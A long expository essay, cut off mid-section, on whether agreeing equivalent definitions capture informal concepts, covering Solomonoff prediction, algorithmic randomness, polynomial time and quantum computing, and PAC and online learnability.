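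This reply doesn't settle what to predict in the short run. We only ever have finitely many observations, and however many zeros we have seen, some universal machine still makes a one more probable next. The reply also concerns an ideal that no computer can reach, because M is uncomputable. Defenders answer that we can approximate M, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for methods of induction.

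The two replies conflict. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable method of assigning probabilities rules out some computable sequence. We can construct the sequence by starting with a zero and then repeatedly adding whichever symbol the method gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the method is. The method gives each added symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it gives to the first n symbols is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ and shrinks to zero.

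Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's method may therefore rule out different sequences. If they do, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply, and the approximations may never agree. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one probability assignment treats as possible something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction thus face a dilemma, because the choice of machine is guaranteed to stop mattering only for the exact method, which nobody can use.

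In 2019, Tom Sterkenburg examined whether Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument and concluded that it does not. He also pointed out a difficulty in approximating the method's predictions. A program can approach M(x) steadily from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the program's estimates of that ratio can move away from the correct value before they eventually converge.

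Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would also build in an assumption about which computable patterns the world can contain. The method's appeal was that it assumed nothing beyond computability. One could also say that the approximations are only tools for estimating probabilities that the reasoner really holds, but it is unclear what would make it true that a person or a computer held uncomputable probabilities. The choice of machine is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, who already regard starting probabilities as personal assumptions and can treat the machine as another. However, they have to give up Solomonoff's hope of a starting point that everyone must share.

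## Random sequences: several groups of equivalent definitions

Changing the machine changes a string's complexity, but not which infinite sequences count as random. We still need to define a random sequence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An endless run of 1s has probability zero, but so does every other particular sequence. No sequence can avoid every set of probability zero, because each sequence belongs to the set that contains only itself. A definition of randomness therefore has to specify which sets of probability zero a random sequence must avoid.

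### Stable frequencies

Richard von Mises wanted random sequences to be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are of geometry. In 1919 he gave two axioms for random sequences of 0s and 1s. The proportion of 1s must approach a limit, and it must approach the same limit in any infinite subsequence that a gambler could select by a rule, using only the earlier terms to decide whether to include the next one. The sequence 101010… satisfies the first axiom, with limit 1/2, but not the second, because every odd-numbered term is 1.

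Von Mises did not say exactly which rules to allow. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, describe proposals by Arthur Copeland in 1928, Hans Reichenbach in 1932 and Karl Popper in 1935 that turned out to be equivalent. All three allowed rules based on whether the last few tosses match a fixed pattern. But the sequence formed by writing out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) satisfies every such rule. Von Mises was not satisfied, because he didn't think a predictable sequence could be random. The three proposals were equivalent, but they clearly did not capture the concept of randomness.

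If we allow every rule that exists mathematically, no sequence qualifies, because some rule picks out exactly the 1s. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that suitable sequences exist for any countable set of rules, and in 1940 Church proposed using the computable rules.

By then Jean Ville had found a problem with every countable set of rules. For a single rule, one can build a sequence toss by toss, alternating 1s and 0s at the places the rule picks and separately at the places it skips, starting with 1 in both cases. In the long run, half of all the tosses are 1s, and so are half of those the rule picks, but at no point have there been more 0s than 1s. With a fair coin, the lead changes infinitely often with probability one. Wald's method extends this construction to countably many rules.

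Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change his theory, because he and Wald cared about applications, in which only finitely many rules matter. Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, distinguishes definitions meant to solve problems within a particular theory of probability from definitions meant to pick out sequences that exemplify certain properties. Ville's sequence is a serious objection to von Mises only if his definition had the second purpose.

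### Tests, programs and bets

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined random sequences using statistical tests. A test is a program that lists finite strings at each level i = 1, 2, 3, … The probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with a string listed at level i must be at most 2⁻ⁱ. A sequence fails the test if it begins with a listed string at every level, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. For example, a test for 0s in all the even places lists at level i the strings of length 2i that have 0s in all i even places. Franklin and Porter note in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) that Martin-Löf random sequences obey the standard laws of probability, including the one that Ville's sequence breaks.

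The second approach identifies randomness with incompressibility. A sequence would count as random if, for some constant c, no program shorter than n − c prints its first n digits, whatever n is. With plain complexity, no sequence meets this condition. Suppose a sequence begins with 101, which is 5 in binary. Given the next five digits as a program, a machine can count them, print 5 in binary and then copy them, which produces the first eight digits. Longer beginnings save more digits, so no constant c is enough. Prefix complexity K prevents this, because a program's length no longer provides information beyond its digits. Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that with K the condition holds for exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences.

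The third approach, betting, goes back to Ville. A betting strategy, or martingale, gives the gambler's capital d(σ) after each string of tosses σ. The capital is never negative, and because the bets are fair,

d(σ) = [d(σ0) + d(σ1)] / 2.

A strategy succeeds on a sequence if its capital grows beyond every bound. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no strategy whose values a program can approximate from below succeeds on it.

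We can turn a successful strategy into a test. If the gambler starts with 1, the probability of ever reaching 2ⁱ is at most 2⁻ⁱ, so level i of the test lists the strings at which the capital reaches 2ⁱ. Compression gives a test too. The sum of 2⁻ᴷ⁽σ⁾ over all strings is at most 1, so the strings that compress by more than i digits have a total probability below 2⁻ⁱ.

To go from a test to a strategy, let dᵢ(σ) be the probability, given the tosses σ, that the whole sequence begins with a string listed at level i. This starts at 2⁻ⁱ or less and reaches 1 once a listed string has come up. Adding up the dᵢ for all levels gives a strategy that starts with at most 1 and succeeds on every sequence that fails the test. We can also use the test to compress the listed strings. Those at level 2i have a total probability of at most 2⁻²ⁱ, so we can give each one a program about i digits shorter than itself.

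These definitions are less independent than they look. According to Bienvenu and colleagues, Martin-Löf's work inspired Schnorr's. Ville had also shown in the 1930s that for any set of sequences with probability zero, some betting strategy makes unbounded gains on every sequence in the set. Tests and betting strategies therefore described the same sets before anyone restricted either to what a program can do.

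### Schnorr's objection

In a textbook that Chen quotes, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi say that the agreement "constitutes evidence that our intuitive notion" of an effectively random sequence coincides with Martin-Löf's definition. In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, which says that this definition and Chaitin's equivalent one in terms of program length satisfactorily define the informal concept. *Randomness* reports that people who work on the foundations of the subject consider the problem solved. But according to Chen, even Delahaye saw complications in his thesis that the Church–Turing thesis does not have.

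Schnorr had proved part of the equivalence but thought the definition too strict. He named Martin-Löf's sequences "hyperzufällig", or hyperrandom (*Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, 2009). He objected first to strategies that a program can only approximate from below. The strategy we built from a test has this defect, because a program may list strings forever, and a gambler calculating dᵢ(σ) may only ever have a lower bound and not know how much to stake. If we require the strategy's values to be computable, we get computable randomness.

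His second objection was that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone to notice. A sequence is Schnorr random if, for every computable strategy and every computable function p that increases without limit, the gambler's capital after n tosses stays below some constant multiple of p(n). Each change removes ways for a sequence to fail, so more sequences count as random. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse is true.

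Schnorr asked what a gambler can calculate and notice, much as Turing asked what a clerk can do. Schnorr's argument comes closest in this debate to a direct analysis, and it counts against Martin-Löf's definition.

The definition can also seem too broad. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal prefix machine halts when coin tosses determine its program. *Equivalent characterizations of partial randomness for a recursively enumerable real* (2008) explains that the binary digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random. Yet anyone who knew which programs halt could calculate every digit. If we let tests use that information, Ω fails, and the sequences that still pass are called 2-random.

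Plain complexity also leads to this stricter notion. By that measure, no sequence has all its beginnings incompressible to within a constant, but some sequences have infinitely many such beginnings. Martin-Löf showed that these sequences are random in his sense. Much later Joseph Miller, and independently André Nies, Frank Stephan and Sebastiaan Terwijn, showed that they are exactly the 2-random ones. This definition doesn't mention the halting problem and uses the complexity measure Kolmogorov started with, so the stricter notion is less artificial than it may seem.

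### Porter's argument

Both rivals have their own versions of the three approaches.

| Notion | Tests | Bets | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr randomness | Each level has a computable probability | Computable, with gains that outpace some computable function | For prefix machines with a computable halting probability |
| Martin-Löf randomness | Level i has probability at most 2⁻ⁱ | Approximable from below | For any prefix machine |
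| 2-randomness | As for Martin-Löf, with answers about halting | As for Martin-Löf, with answers about halting | As for Martin-Löf, with answers about halting |

The three definitions in each row are equivalent. *A Learning-Theoretic Characterisation of Martin-Löf Randomness and Schnorr Randomness* (Zaffora Blando, 2019) adds a fourth approach, based on learning from data, for two of the rows.

In a 2021 paper that Chen quotes at length, Porter used this situation to argue against the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis:

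1. Equivalence is evidence of capture only where there is a single group of equivalent definitions, with no serious rival outside it.
2. Computability meets this condition.
3. Randomness does not, because some definitions that are not equivalent to Martin-Löf's have equivalents of their own.
4. The equivalences are therefore not evidence that Martin-Löf's definition captures the informal concept.

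The third premise rests on theorems, apart from the judgement that the rivals are serious. The first premise seems too strong. The primitive recursive functions also have several equivalent definitions, but nobody thinks this weakens the case for the larger class of computable functions. Porter can reply that the primitive recursive functions are not a serious rival. We know this from Ackermann's function, which is not primitive recursive. But recognizing that anyone can calculate it takes a judgement about the informal concept, so counting groups of equivalent definitions is not enough.

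We can reach the same conclusion without that premise, because agreement that was likely anyway is weak evidence. The definitions based on tests, bets and programs agree in every row of the table, and at most one row can be exactly right, so they would have agreed in Martin-Löf's row whether or not it was the right one. Selection also makes such agreement likely among well-known notions. Franklin and Porter say that researchers typically focus on notions with several equivalent definitions or other useful connections.

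Porter calls this recurring agreement schematic equivalence. We choose how much computing power to allow in the search for patterns, define tests, bets and programs accordingly, and find that the resulting definitions agree. According to Porter, this explains what the different notions of randomness have in common, and it gives researchers who have found one or two definitions a reason to look for the others. The proofs above support him, since they link improbability, profit and compression without determining how much computing power to allow.

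Porter also concludes that there is no single intuitive conception of randomness for one definition to capture. This doesn't follow just from there being several groups of definitions, because one group could be right and the others wrong. The conclusion also needs evidence about the informal concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* provides some by noting that we ordinarily call outcomes random when they occur haphazardly, unpredictably or by chance, and that these are three distinct notions.

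### Replies on behalf of Martin-Löf

*An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) calls Martin-Löf's notion central, partly because the properties of its sequences match our intuitions. This reply appeals to particular cases, as the argument from Ackermann's function does. If a sequence is computably random but not Martin-Löf random, then for every c it has a beginning that compresses by more than c digits. A defender of Martin-Löf's notion can say that a sequence with so much regularity is plainly not random, but Schnorr could answer that no gambler can use the regularity to win. The defender takes randomness to be lack of pattern and Schnorr takes it to be unpredictability, as Porter would expect.

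Martin-Löf's definition also has the technical advantage of a universal test, meaning one that a sequence fails if it fails any test at all. We can list all the tests and form level i of the universal one by combining level i + 1 of the first, level i + 2 of the second, and so on. The probabilities add up to at most 2⁻ⁱ. No computable betting strategy is universal in this way, because Putnam's construction, applied to bets, gives a computable sequence on which the strategy fails, and another computable strategy could predict every digit of that sequence. This favours Martin-Löf's definition over Schnorr's, but not over 2-randomness, which also has a universal test.

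Li and Vitányi can defend their claim differently, since they claimed only to describe sequences that are *effectively* random. This restriction seems to exclude 2-randomness, whose tests can use information about which programs halt, because no algorithm can compute that information. It doesn't exclude Schnorr's notions, because he and Martin-Löf disagree about whether an effective strategy has to be computable or need only be approximable from below.

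Wald's work may offer another route to Martin-Löf's definition. In 1938 he proposed using rules that, with probability one, pick only finitely many tosses of a fair coin. A sequence would then be random only if no such rule picked infinitely many of its tosses. Bienvenu and colleagues remark that with computable rules this gives exactly the Martin-Löf random sequences. The agreement would be impressive, since Wald was defending von Mises's frequency theory and wrote decades before Martin-Löf.

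But the remark seems to need a further restriction on the rules, because Ω is otherwise a counterexample. A program can produce better and better approximations to Ω. Consider the rule that picks the next toss whenever the tosses so far match the current approximation for more digits than ever before. On Ω it picks infinitely many tosses. On any other sequence it eventually stops picking, because the approximations settle on a digit that differs from the sequence's. The rule is computable and meets Wald's condition, so Ω is not random by his definition, although it is Martin-Löf random. Without a further restriction, Wald's idea leads to a stricter notion that logicians now call weak 2-randomness.

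## Polynomial time and the challenge from quantum computing

The definitions of computability do not limit how long a calculation may take. We can factor a number mechanically by trying to divide it by every smaller number in turn, but this would take far too long for a 400-digit number. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two 400-digit numbers takes at most 2,000 divisions, or five for each digit of the smaller number.

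Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. Each extra binary digit doubles the work of trial division, so the time grows like 2ⁿ. A problem belongs to the class P, or polynomial time, if some Turing machine solves every instance of length n in at most c · nᵏ steps, where c and k are fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds both proposed in 1965 that a problem is feasible, meaning that people can solve it in practice, if it has a polynomial-time method. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis says that the feasible problems are exactly those that a reasonable model of computation can solve in polynomial time.

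### Three tapes on one

The thesis would be of little use if every new machine design changed the class. Suppose a machine has three tapes, each with its own reading head, and runs for 1,000 steps. No head moves more than 1,000 squares from where it started, so the machine uses at most 2,001 squares of each tape. A one-tape machine can store all three tapes by writing three symbols in each square, with marks to show where the heads are. It imitates each step by sweeping across the used squares to read the marked symbols, then sweeping back to make the changes. This takes about 4,000 moves per step, or about four million for the whole computation. T steps on three tapes therefore become about 4T² on one, and a method that took n² steps takes about 4n⁴, which is still polynomial.

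Narrower classes, such as linear time, depend on the number of tapes. A two-tape machine can check whether a string reads the same backwards in time proportional to n, but a one-tape machine needs time proportional to n². P also stays the same for random access machines, which, like modern computers, can fetch any stored number in one step, because a Turing machine can simulate them in roughly the cube of their running time.

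### Definitions without machines

Cobham also defined the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines. He built them from a few basic functions by a recursion that runs through a number's binary digits, so a number with 60 binary digits takes 60 rounds instead of about 2⁶⁰. This recursion is still too powerful by itself, because doubling a string's length in every round produces 2ⁿ symbols after n rounds. Cobham therefore required each new function to stay below one already defined, and included a basic function that grows just fast enough to allow polynomial lengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these two features are hard to justify except by their effect. His definition's agreement with the machine definition is less impressive because he had more or less built in the polynomial limit.

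In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook defined exactly Cobham's class without an explicit limit on growth. They divided a function's arguments into two kinds and let only one kind control a recursion. A value that a recursion is still building has to be passed as the other kind. Doubling a string's length requires a recursion on that string, so a recursion can't keep doubling the value it is building.

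In 1982, Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi independently characterized P in terms of logic. First-order logic can't express that two points of a network are connected by a path, because the path may have any length. They added an operator that can define the set of points reachable from a given point, by starting with that point and repeatedly adding neighbours until nothing new appears. If the elements of a structure come in a fixed order, the properties definable in this logic are exactly those in P. Immerman took the theorem as a sign that P is "a class whose fundamental nature goes beyond the machine models".

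Without the order, the logic can't express whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which a machine can decide in a single pass. A machine always has an order available, because its tape holds the input in sequence. The agreement therefore holds only for ordered structures, and nobody knows whether any logic matches P on structures without an order.

### What counts as reasonable

Suppose a random access machine can multiply two numbers of any size in a single step. If it starts with 2 and squares repeatedly, it gets 4, 16, 256, then 65,536. After n squarings, the number has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits. After sixty, it has more than a billion billion, and a Turing machine would need at least one step per digit to write it down. Schönhage examined what such machines can do in *On the Power of Random Access Machines* (1979). In the same year, Adi Shamir showed that if they can also divide in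 one step, they can factor numbers in polynomial time.

Bernstein and Vazirani (1997), in *Quantum Complexity Theory*, take "reasonable" to mean physically realizable in principle, which excludes machines that multiply numbers of any length in one step. The exclusion is easy to defend, since no device can handle a billion billion digits as quickly as two. We could also keep the machine but count more steps for multiplying longer numbers, which reduces the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time to P. Both approaches require a judgement about what counts as one step, and the claim that all reasonable models agree depends on that judgement.

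Defining "reasonable" by the agreement itself would be worse. Peter van Emde Boas grouped together all models that can simulate Turing machines and be simulated by them with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory. If only these models are reasonable, then reasonable models agree by definition. His other group contains idealized parallel computers that can solve in polynomial time anything an ordinary machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One physical objection to them is that if the number of processors doubles at every step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ after a hundred steps, but signals no faster than light can reach only a region whose volume grows with the cube of the time. Most researchers believe that the parallel machines are more powerful, but nobody has proved it.

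### A robust class need not be the feasible one

A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of n symbols runs in polynomial time. For an input of just two symbols, it takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A method that takes 2 to the power n/1,000,000 steps runs in exponential time, but it handles an input of 30 million symbols in about a billion steps. A method that takes n² steps would need 900 trillion steps for the same input.

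Defenders of the thesis reply that such running times rarely come up. When people find a polynomial-time method for a problem they care about, it usually works in practice, and this record resembles the run of successes that supported Church's thesis. There are also exceptions in the other direction, since programs often quickly find values that make a long logical formula true, although every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

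The agreement between models can't settle the question, because it holds equally well for classes that nobody considers feasible. One example is EXP, the class of problems solvable in 2 to the power nᵏ steps for some fixed k. Cubing that number of steps only triples the exponent, so EXP is also the same on one tape, on many tapes and on random access machines. It also has its own definition in logic, as do several other classes. Since the agreement occurs at every level, it can't show which level is right, as in Porter's argument about randomness.

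Whether a problem is in P also doesn't depend on any finite set of inputs, since a machine can store their answers in a table. People only solve finitely many instances, so strictly speaking nothing they manage or fail to compute could show that P misclassifies a problem. I think P is best seen as an explication in Carnap's sense. It is exact, simple and extremely fruitful, and it matches feasibility about as well as one could hope, given that feasibility depends on the hardware and on how long someone is willing to wait.

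### The extended thesis and Shor's algorithm

The extended Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any reasonable model of computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Bernstein and Vazirani's version uses a probabilistic Turing machine, which can toss coins and may occasionally err. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the thesis as an empirical hypothesis about what the laws of physics allow. Quantum computers threaten the extended thesis but not the original, because a Turing machine can simulate them given enough time.

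The models that agreed on P were all based on the assumption that computers obey classical physics. In 1982 Richard Feynman pointed out that the obvious way to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary computer takes exponential time. Describing 200 particles with two possible states each requires 2²⁰⁰ numbers, one for each combination of states. These numbers, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex, and the square of an amplitude's size is the probability of observing that combination.

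Because amplitudes can be negative, they can cancel. Suppose an operation takes 0 to 0 or 1 with amplitude 1/√2 each, and takes 1 to 0 with amplitude 1/√2 and to 1 with amplitude −1/√2. If we start with 0, apply the operation once and look, we see 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we apply it twice before looking, the two paths that end in 1 have amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The amplitudes of the two paths that end in 0 add up to 1, so we are certain to see 0. A quantum algorithm is designed so that the paths to wrong answers cancel in this way.

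Bernstein and Vazirani gave what they called the first formal evidence against the extended thesis. They found a problem that quantum Turing machines can solve in polynomial time and probabilistic ones can't, provided that both get their data by querying an oracle, a black box that answers in one step. Daniel Simon later found a problem of this kind with an exponential gap. The weakness of such results is that in practice the oracle would be a program, and a classical computer might do better by examining its code.

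Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring needs no oracle. To factor 15, we choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide the powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and this cycle of four then repeats. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and its neighbours 3 and 5 are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, the neighbours usually share a factor with the number, which Euclid's method finds. If they don't, we try again with another choice. The difficulty is finding the length of the cycle, which for a 400-digit number may have hundreds of digits. Shor's algorithm calculates the remainders for a huge range of powers in superposition, meaning all at once with an amplitude for each. It then combines the amplitudes so that they mostly cancel except at values that reveal the cycle's length.

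This contradicts the extended thesis only if someone can build the machine and no classical method factors in polynomial time. The best classical method known, the general number field sieve, takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, but a faster one may exist. A proof of quantum superiority is also a long way off, as Bernstein and Vazirani explain. A classical computer could predict the outcome of any quantum computation by adding up the contributions of exponentially many paths. To prove that it can't make this prediction in polynomial time, one would first have to show that this kind of counting is hard, which would be a major breakthrough.

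### Quantum models and their amplitudes

Quantum models of computation are also equivalent to one another. Andrew Yao proved that quantum Turing machines and quantum circuits, which apply a fixed series of operations to quantum bits, or qubits, can simulate each other with a polynomial slowdown. Later models that start from quite different ideas are equivalent to these. Adiabatic computing puts a system in its lowest energy state and slowly changes the forces on it until its lowest energy state represents the answer. Measurement-based computing prepares a large entangled state and computes only by measuring its qubits one at a time. Efficient computation thus has two groups of equivalent definitions, one classical and one quantum, unless someone finds a fast classical simulation of quantum computers, which would merge them.

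The quantum definition had to be repaired because early versions allowed any complex numbers as amplitudes. Let H again be a set of whole numbers for which no Turing machine can decide membership. Let p be the decimal whose kth digit is 3 if k is in H and 6 if it isn't, and suppose a machine prints a 1 with amplitude √p. If we run it many times, the proportion of 1s approaches p, and a constant multiple of 100ᵏ runs is enough to determine the first k digits reliably. The machine can therefore decide whether k is in H, and can do so in polynomial time if we represent k by a row of n = 10ᵏ strokes, since 100ᵏ is then n². Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved in 1997 that unrestricted amplitudes let quantum machines decide uncomputable sets in polynomial time.

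Nobody could build this machine without already knowing the digits of p. Its definition contains the answer, as did the notation for numbers that marked the members of H. Bernstein and Vazirani modified David Deutsch's 1985 definition to allow only amplitudes that an algorithm can compute to n binary digits in time polynomial in n. This restriction does not reduce what the machines can compute efficiently, because the amplitudes 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and 1 are enough for a universal quantum machine. Bernstein and Vazirani also proved that errors at worst add up from step to step, so if every step of a million-step computation is accurate to one part in a hundred million, the final error is at most 1 per cent.

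The repair is physically justified, since no experimenter can set an amplitude with unlimited precision. But the new condition relies on classical computability, and the people who proposed it already knew which functions a quantum machine ought to be able to compute. So the fact that repaired quantum machines compute only what Turing machines can is little independent evidence for the original thesis.

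### Quantum advantage in the laboratory

Experimenters claim a quantum advantage when a quantum computer does something that classical computers apparently can't do in a reasonable time. Later classical work often weakens these claims. In 2025 the company D-Wave said that its machine had simulated the behaviour of hundreds of entangled qubits and that no classical computer could do the same. Gazeta.ru's *Обычный ноутбук впервые смог «догнать» квантовый компьютер* (2026) reports that Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York then solved the problem classically, running the first calculations on Tindall's laptop. They compressed the quantum state into a network of linked tables and adapted an algorithm from the 1980s to work with it. Their results matched D-Wave's data.

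A more basic difficulty is that a quantum computer's answer may be too hard for a classical computer to check (Starr, 2026, *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*). IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) presents three papers that try to get round this by building checks into the computation. In one of them, by IBM and the University of Chicago, the computation used 70 logical qubits and took about 15 minutes (TechSpot, 2026, *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough*). A logical qubit is spread over several physical ones so that errors can be detected. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 "T gates", which matter because a classical computer can efficiently simulate circuits of this type that have none. IBM has invited others to try to refute its claim (Greene,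 2026, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*), and it points to a public tracker that compares such claims with the best classical methods.

Another experiment avoids the difficulty of checking by using a game. РБК-Україна's *Межа можливостей ПК* describes how researchers secretly divided all strings of a given length into two equal groups, A and B. The player has to return a member of B. A classical player receives a random member of A. With four strings, picking one of the other three succeeds two times in three, but the chance falls towards one half as the strings get longer. A quantum player receives all of A in superposition and can turn it into a superposition of B before measuring. The researchers ran the game with up to 55 qubits on Quantinuum's H2 computer and got results that they say no classical player could match. However, the two players start with different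 inputs. The game shows that quantum data can be more useful than a classical sample, whereas the extended thesis is about how fast machines can solve the same problem from the same input.

No single experiment can refute the extended thesis, because the thesis is about how running times grow and each experiment has a fixed size. Factoring ever larger numbers would be much better evidence against it, since anyone can check the answer by multiplication. But none of these experiments factored a number that classical computers could not.

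The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that engineers can't reduce the noise in quantum devices enough for error correction to work on a large scale. In late 2024 a team at Google reported that the error rate of a logical qubit fell by about half each time they enlarged the code protecting it, which is what error correction requires. This counts against Kalai, although the team only stored one logical qubit and didn't run a long algorithm. If Kalai is right, the quantum models will still be equivalent to one another, but none of them will be reasonable in Bernstein and Vazirani's sense, so they won't refute the extended thesis.

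## Learnability: definitions that agree, and where they separate

Computability and polynomial time concern problems for which people can write exact instructions. Often they have only examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and want a rule that will sort new ones. In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave an exact definition of when such a rule can be learned from examples. Several very different definitions agree with his, while others agree with one another but not with his.

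### Learning a threshold

Suppose a melon is ripe if it weighs at least t grams, and we want to find t from melons that have been weighed and labelled 1 for ripe or 0 for unripe. In learning theory, a concept is a rule that labels every point 0 or 1, and a concept class is a set of concepts, one of which is correct. Here the points are weights on a line, and the class has one concept for each possible threshold t.

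Learning theorists call Valiant's definition PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". A learner is a function that takes a labelled sample and returns a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution as the sample. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learner such that, for any ε and δ above zero, some number n of examples is enough for the learner's rule to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same n must work whichever concept in the class is correct and whatever distribution the examples come from.

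For thresholds, the learner can guess that t is the smallest weight labelled 1. It then mislabels only melons that weigh between the true t and the guess. Its error exceeds 5 per cent only if no example fell in the range of weights just above t that contains 5 per cent of all melons. With n examples, the probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which is below 1 per cent for n = 90.

A class shatters a set of points if its concepts give those points every possible combination of labels. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, since no threshold labels the lighter of two melons 1 and the heavier one 0. Convex polygons have infinite VC dimension because, for any number of points on a circle, we can draw a convex polygon that contains exactly the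 ones we choose.

No learner can PAC learn a class of infinite VC dimension. Suppose the class shatters 2m equally likely points, and we choose their labels by tossing coins. After m examples, the learner can only guess the labels of the points it has not seen, and there are at least m of these. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so some labelling gives it an expected error of at least 1/4. If the VC dimension is infinite, this argument works for every m.

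If the VC dimension is finite, the class has uniform convergence, which means that on a large enough sample, with high probability, every concept's error rate is within ε of its true error. The learner can then choose any concept that fits the sample, because a bad one is unlikely to fit by luck. Even if the class is infinite, it produces relatively few labellings of a large sample. Thresholds produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings of 20 points, and a class of VC dimension d produces at most (n + 1)ᵈ labellings of n points. As n grows, the chance that a given bad concept fits by luck shrinks much faster than this bound grows.

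PAC learnability, uniform convergence and finite VC dimension therefore coincide. In *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) credit this characterization to Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth, who built on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1971 when observed frequencies approach the true probabilities of many events at once, and Valiant independently asked what a machine can learn. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, which finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee.

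### Keeping only a few examples

A learner of thresholds can discard every example except the smallest weight labelled 1 and still reconstruct a rule that labels the whole sample correctly. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, four examples are enough, one for each side. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Warmuth defined a sample compression scheme as a method that keeps at most a fixed number of examples from a sample of any size, perhaps with a few extra bits, and reconstructs from them a rule that fits the whole sample.

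Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any class with a sample compression scheme of fixed size is PAC learnable. The scheme's rule depends only on the examples it keeps, so the others are a fair test of the rule. Because there are relatively few ways to choose a handful of examples, a bad rule is unlikely to pass this test by luck. They also asked whether every PAC learnable class has such a scheme. About thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved that it does, with a size exponential in the VC dimension d. Their scheme trains on several small parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. The number of parts depends on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which points and concepts swap roles, and this dimension can be exponentially larger than d.

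Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a size proportional to d is enough, and showed by a simple counting argument that every class needs at least d/5. In April 2026, *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* still described the conjecture as wide open. Later that year, Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced the exponential size to a constant multiple of d² log² d in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, which leaves the original conjecture open. Most of the examples their scheme keeps need no labels, because they serve only to pick out a short list of candidate concepts. The rest determine how much each candidate's vote counts. An AI system found the proof for about $344, and the authors simplified it and take responsibility for its correctness.

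Compression is a more impressive addition to the group than another statistical condition would have been, because its definition doesn't mention probability and for thirty years nobody knew whether it would agree with the others. The definitions agree exactly on which classes are learnable, but the known bounds on how hard a class is to learn match only up to a polynomial.

### Opponents and privacy

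In online learning, an opponent chooses the points one at a time instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The learner predicts each point's label, and the opponent then reveals the correct one. The opponent can adapt to the learner's earlier predictions, but some concept in the class must fit all the labels revealed. A class is online learnable in this setting if some learner never makes more than a fixed number of mistakes.

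The smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension. It is defined using a tree in which each point leads to one next point if its label is 0 and to another if its label is 1. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth of such a tree for which every path from top to bottom fits some concept in the class. An opponent can force that many mistakes by following the tree and declaring every prediction wrong. The learner can limit mistakes to the same number by always predicting the label whose remaining concepts have the higher Littlestone dimension, because each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one.

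Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent asks about the middle of the interval where t might lie, says that the learner is wrong, and repeats the question in the half that remains. The interval can always be halved again, so the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever. If only 1,024 thresholds were possible, the opponent could force no more than ten.

Differential privacy limits how much a learner's output can reveal about any one person's data. Let S and S′ be samples that differ in a single example. For any set E of possible outputs, the algorithm A must satisfy

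P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ eᵃ · P(A(S′) ∈ E) + b.

With a = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent, plus b. Privacy is pure if b is zero and approximate if b is negligible for large samples. Our simple learner of thresholds is not private, because it outputs the weight of one person's melon.

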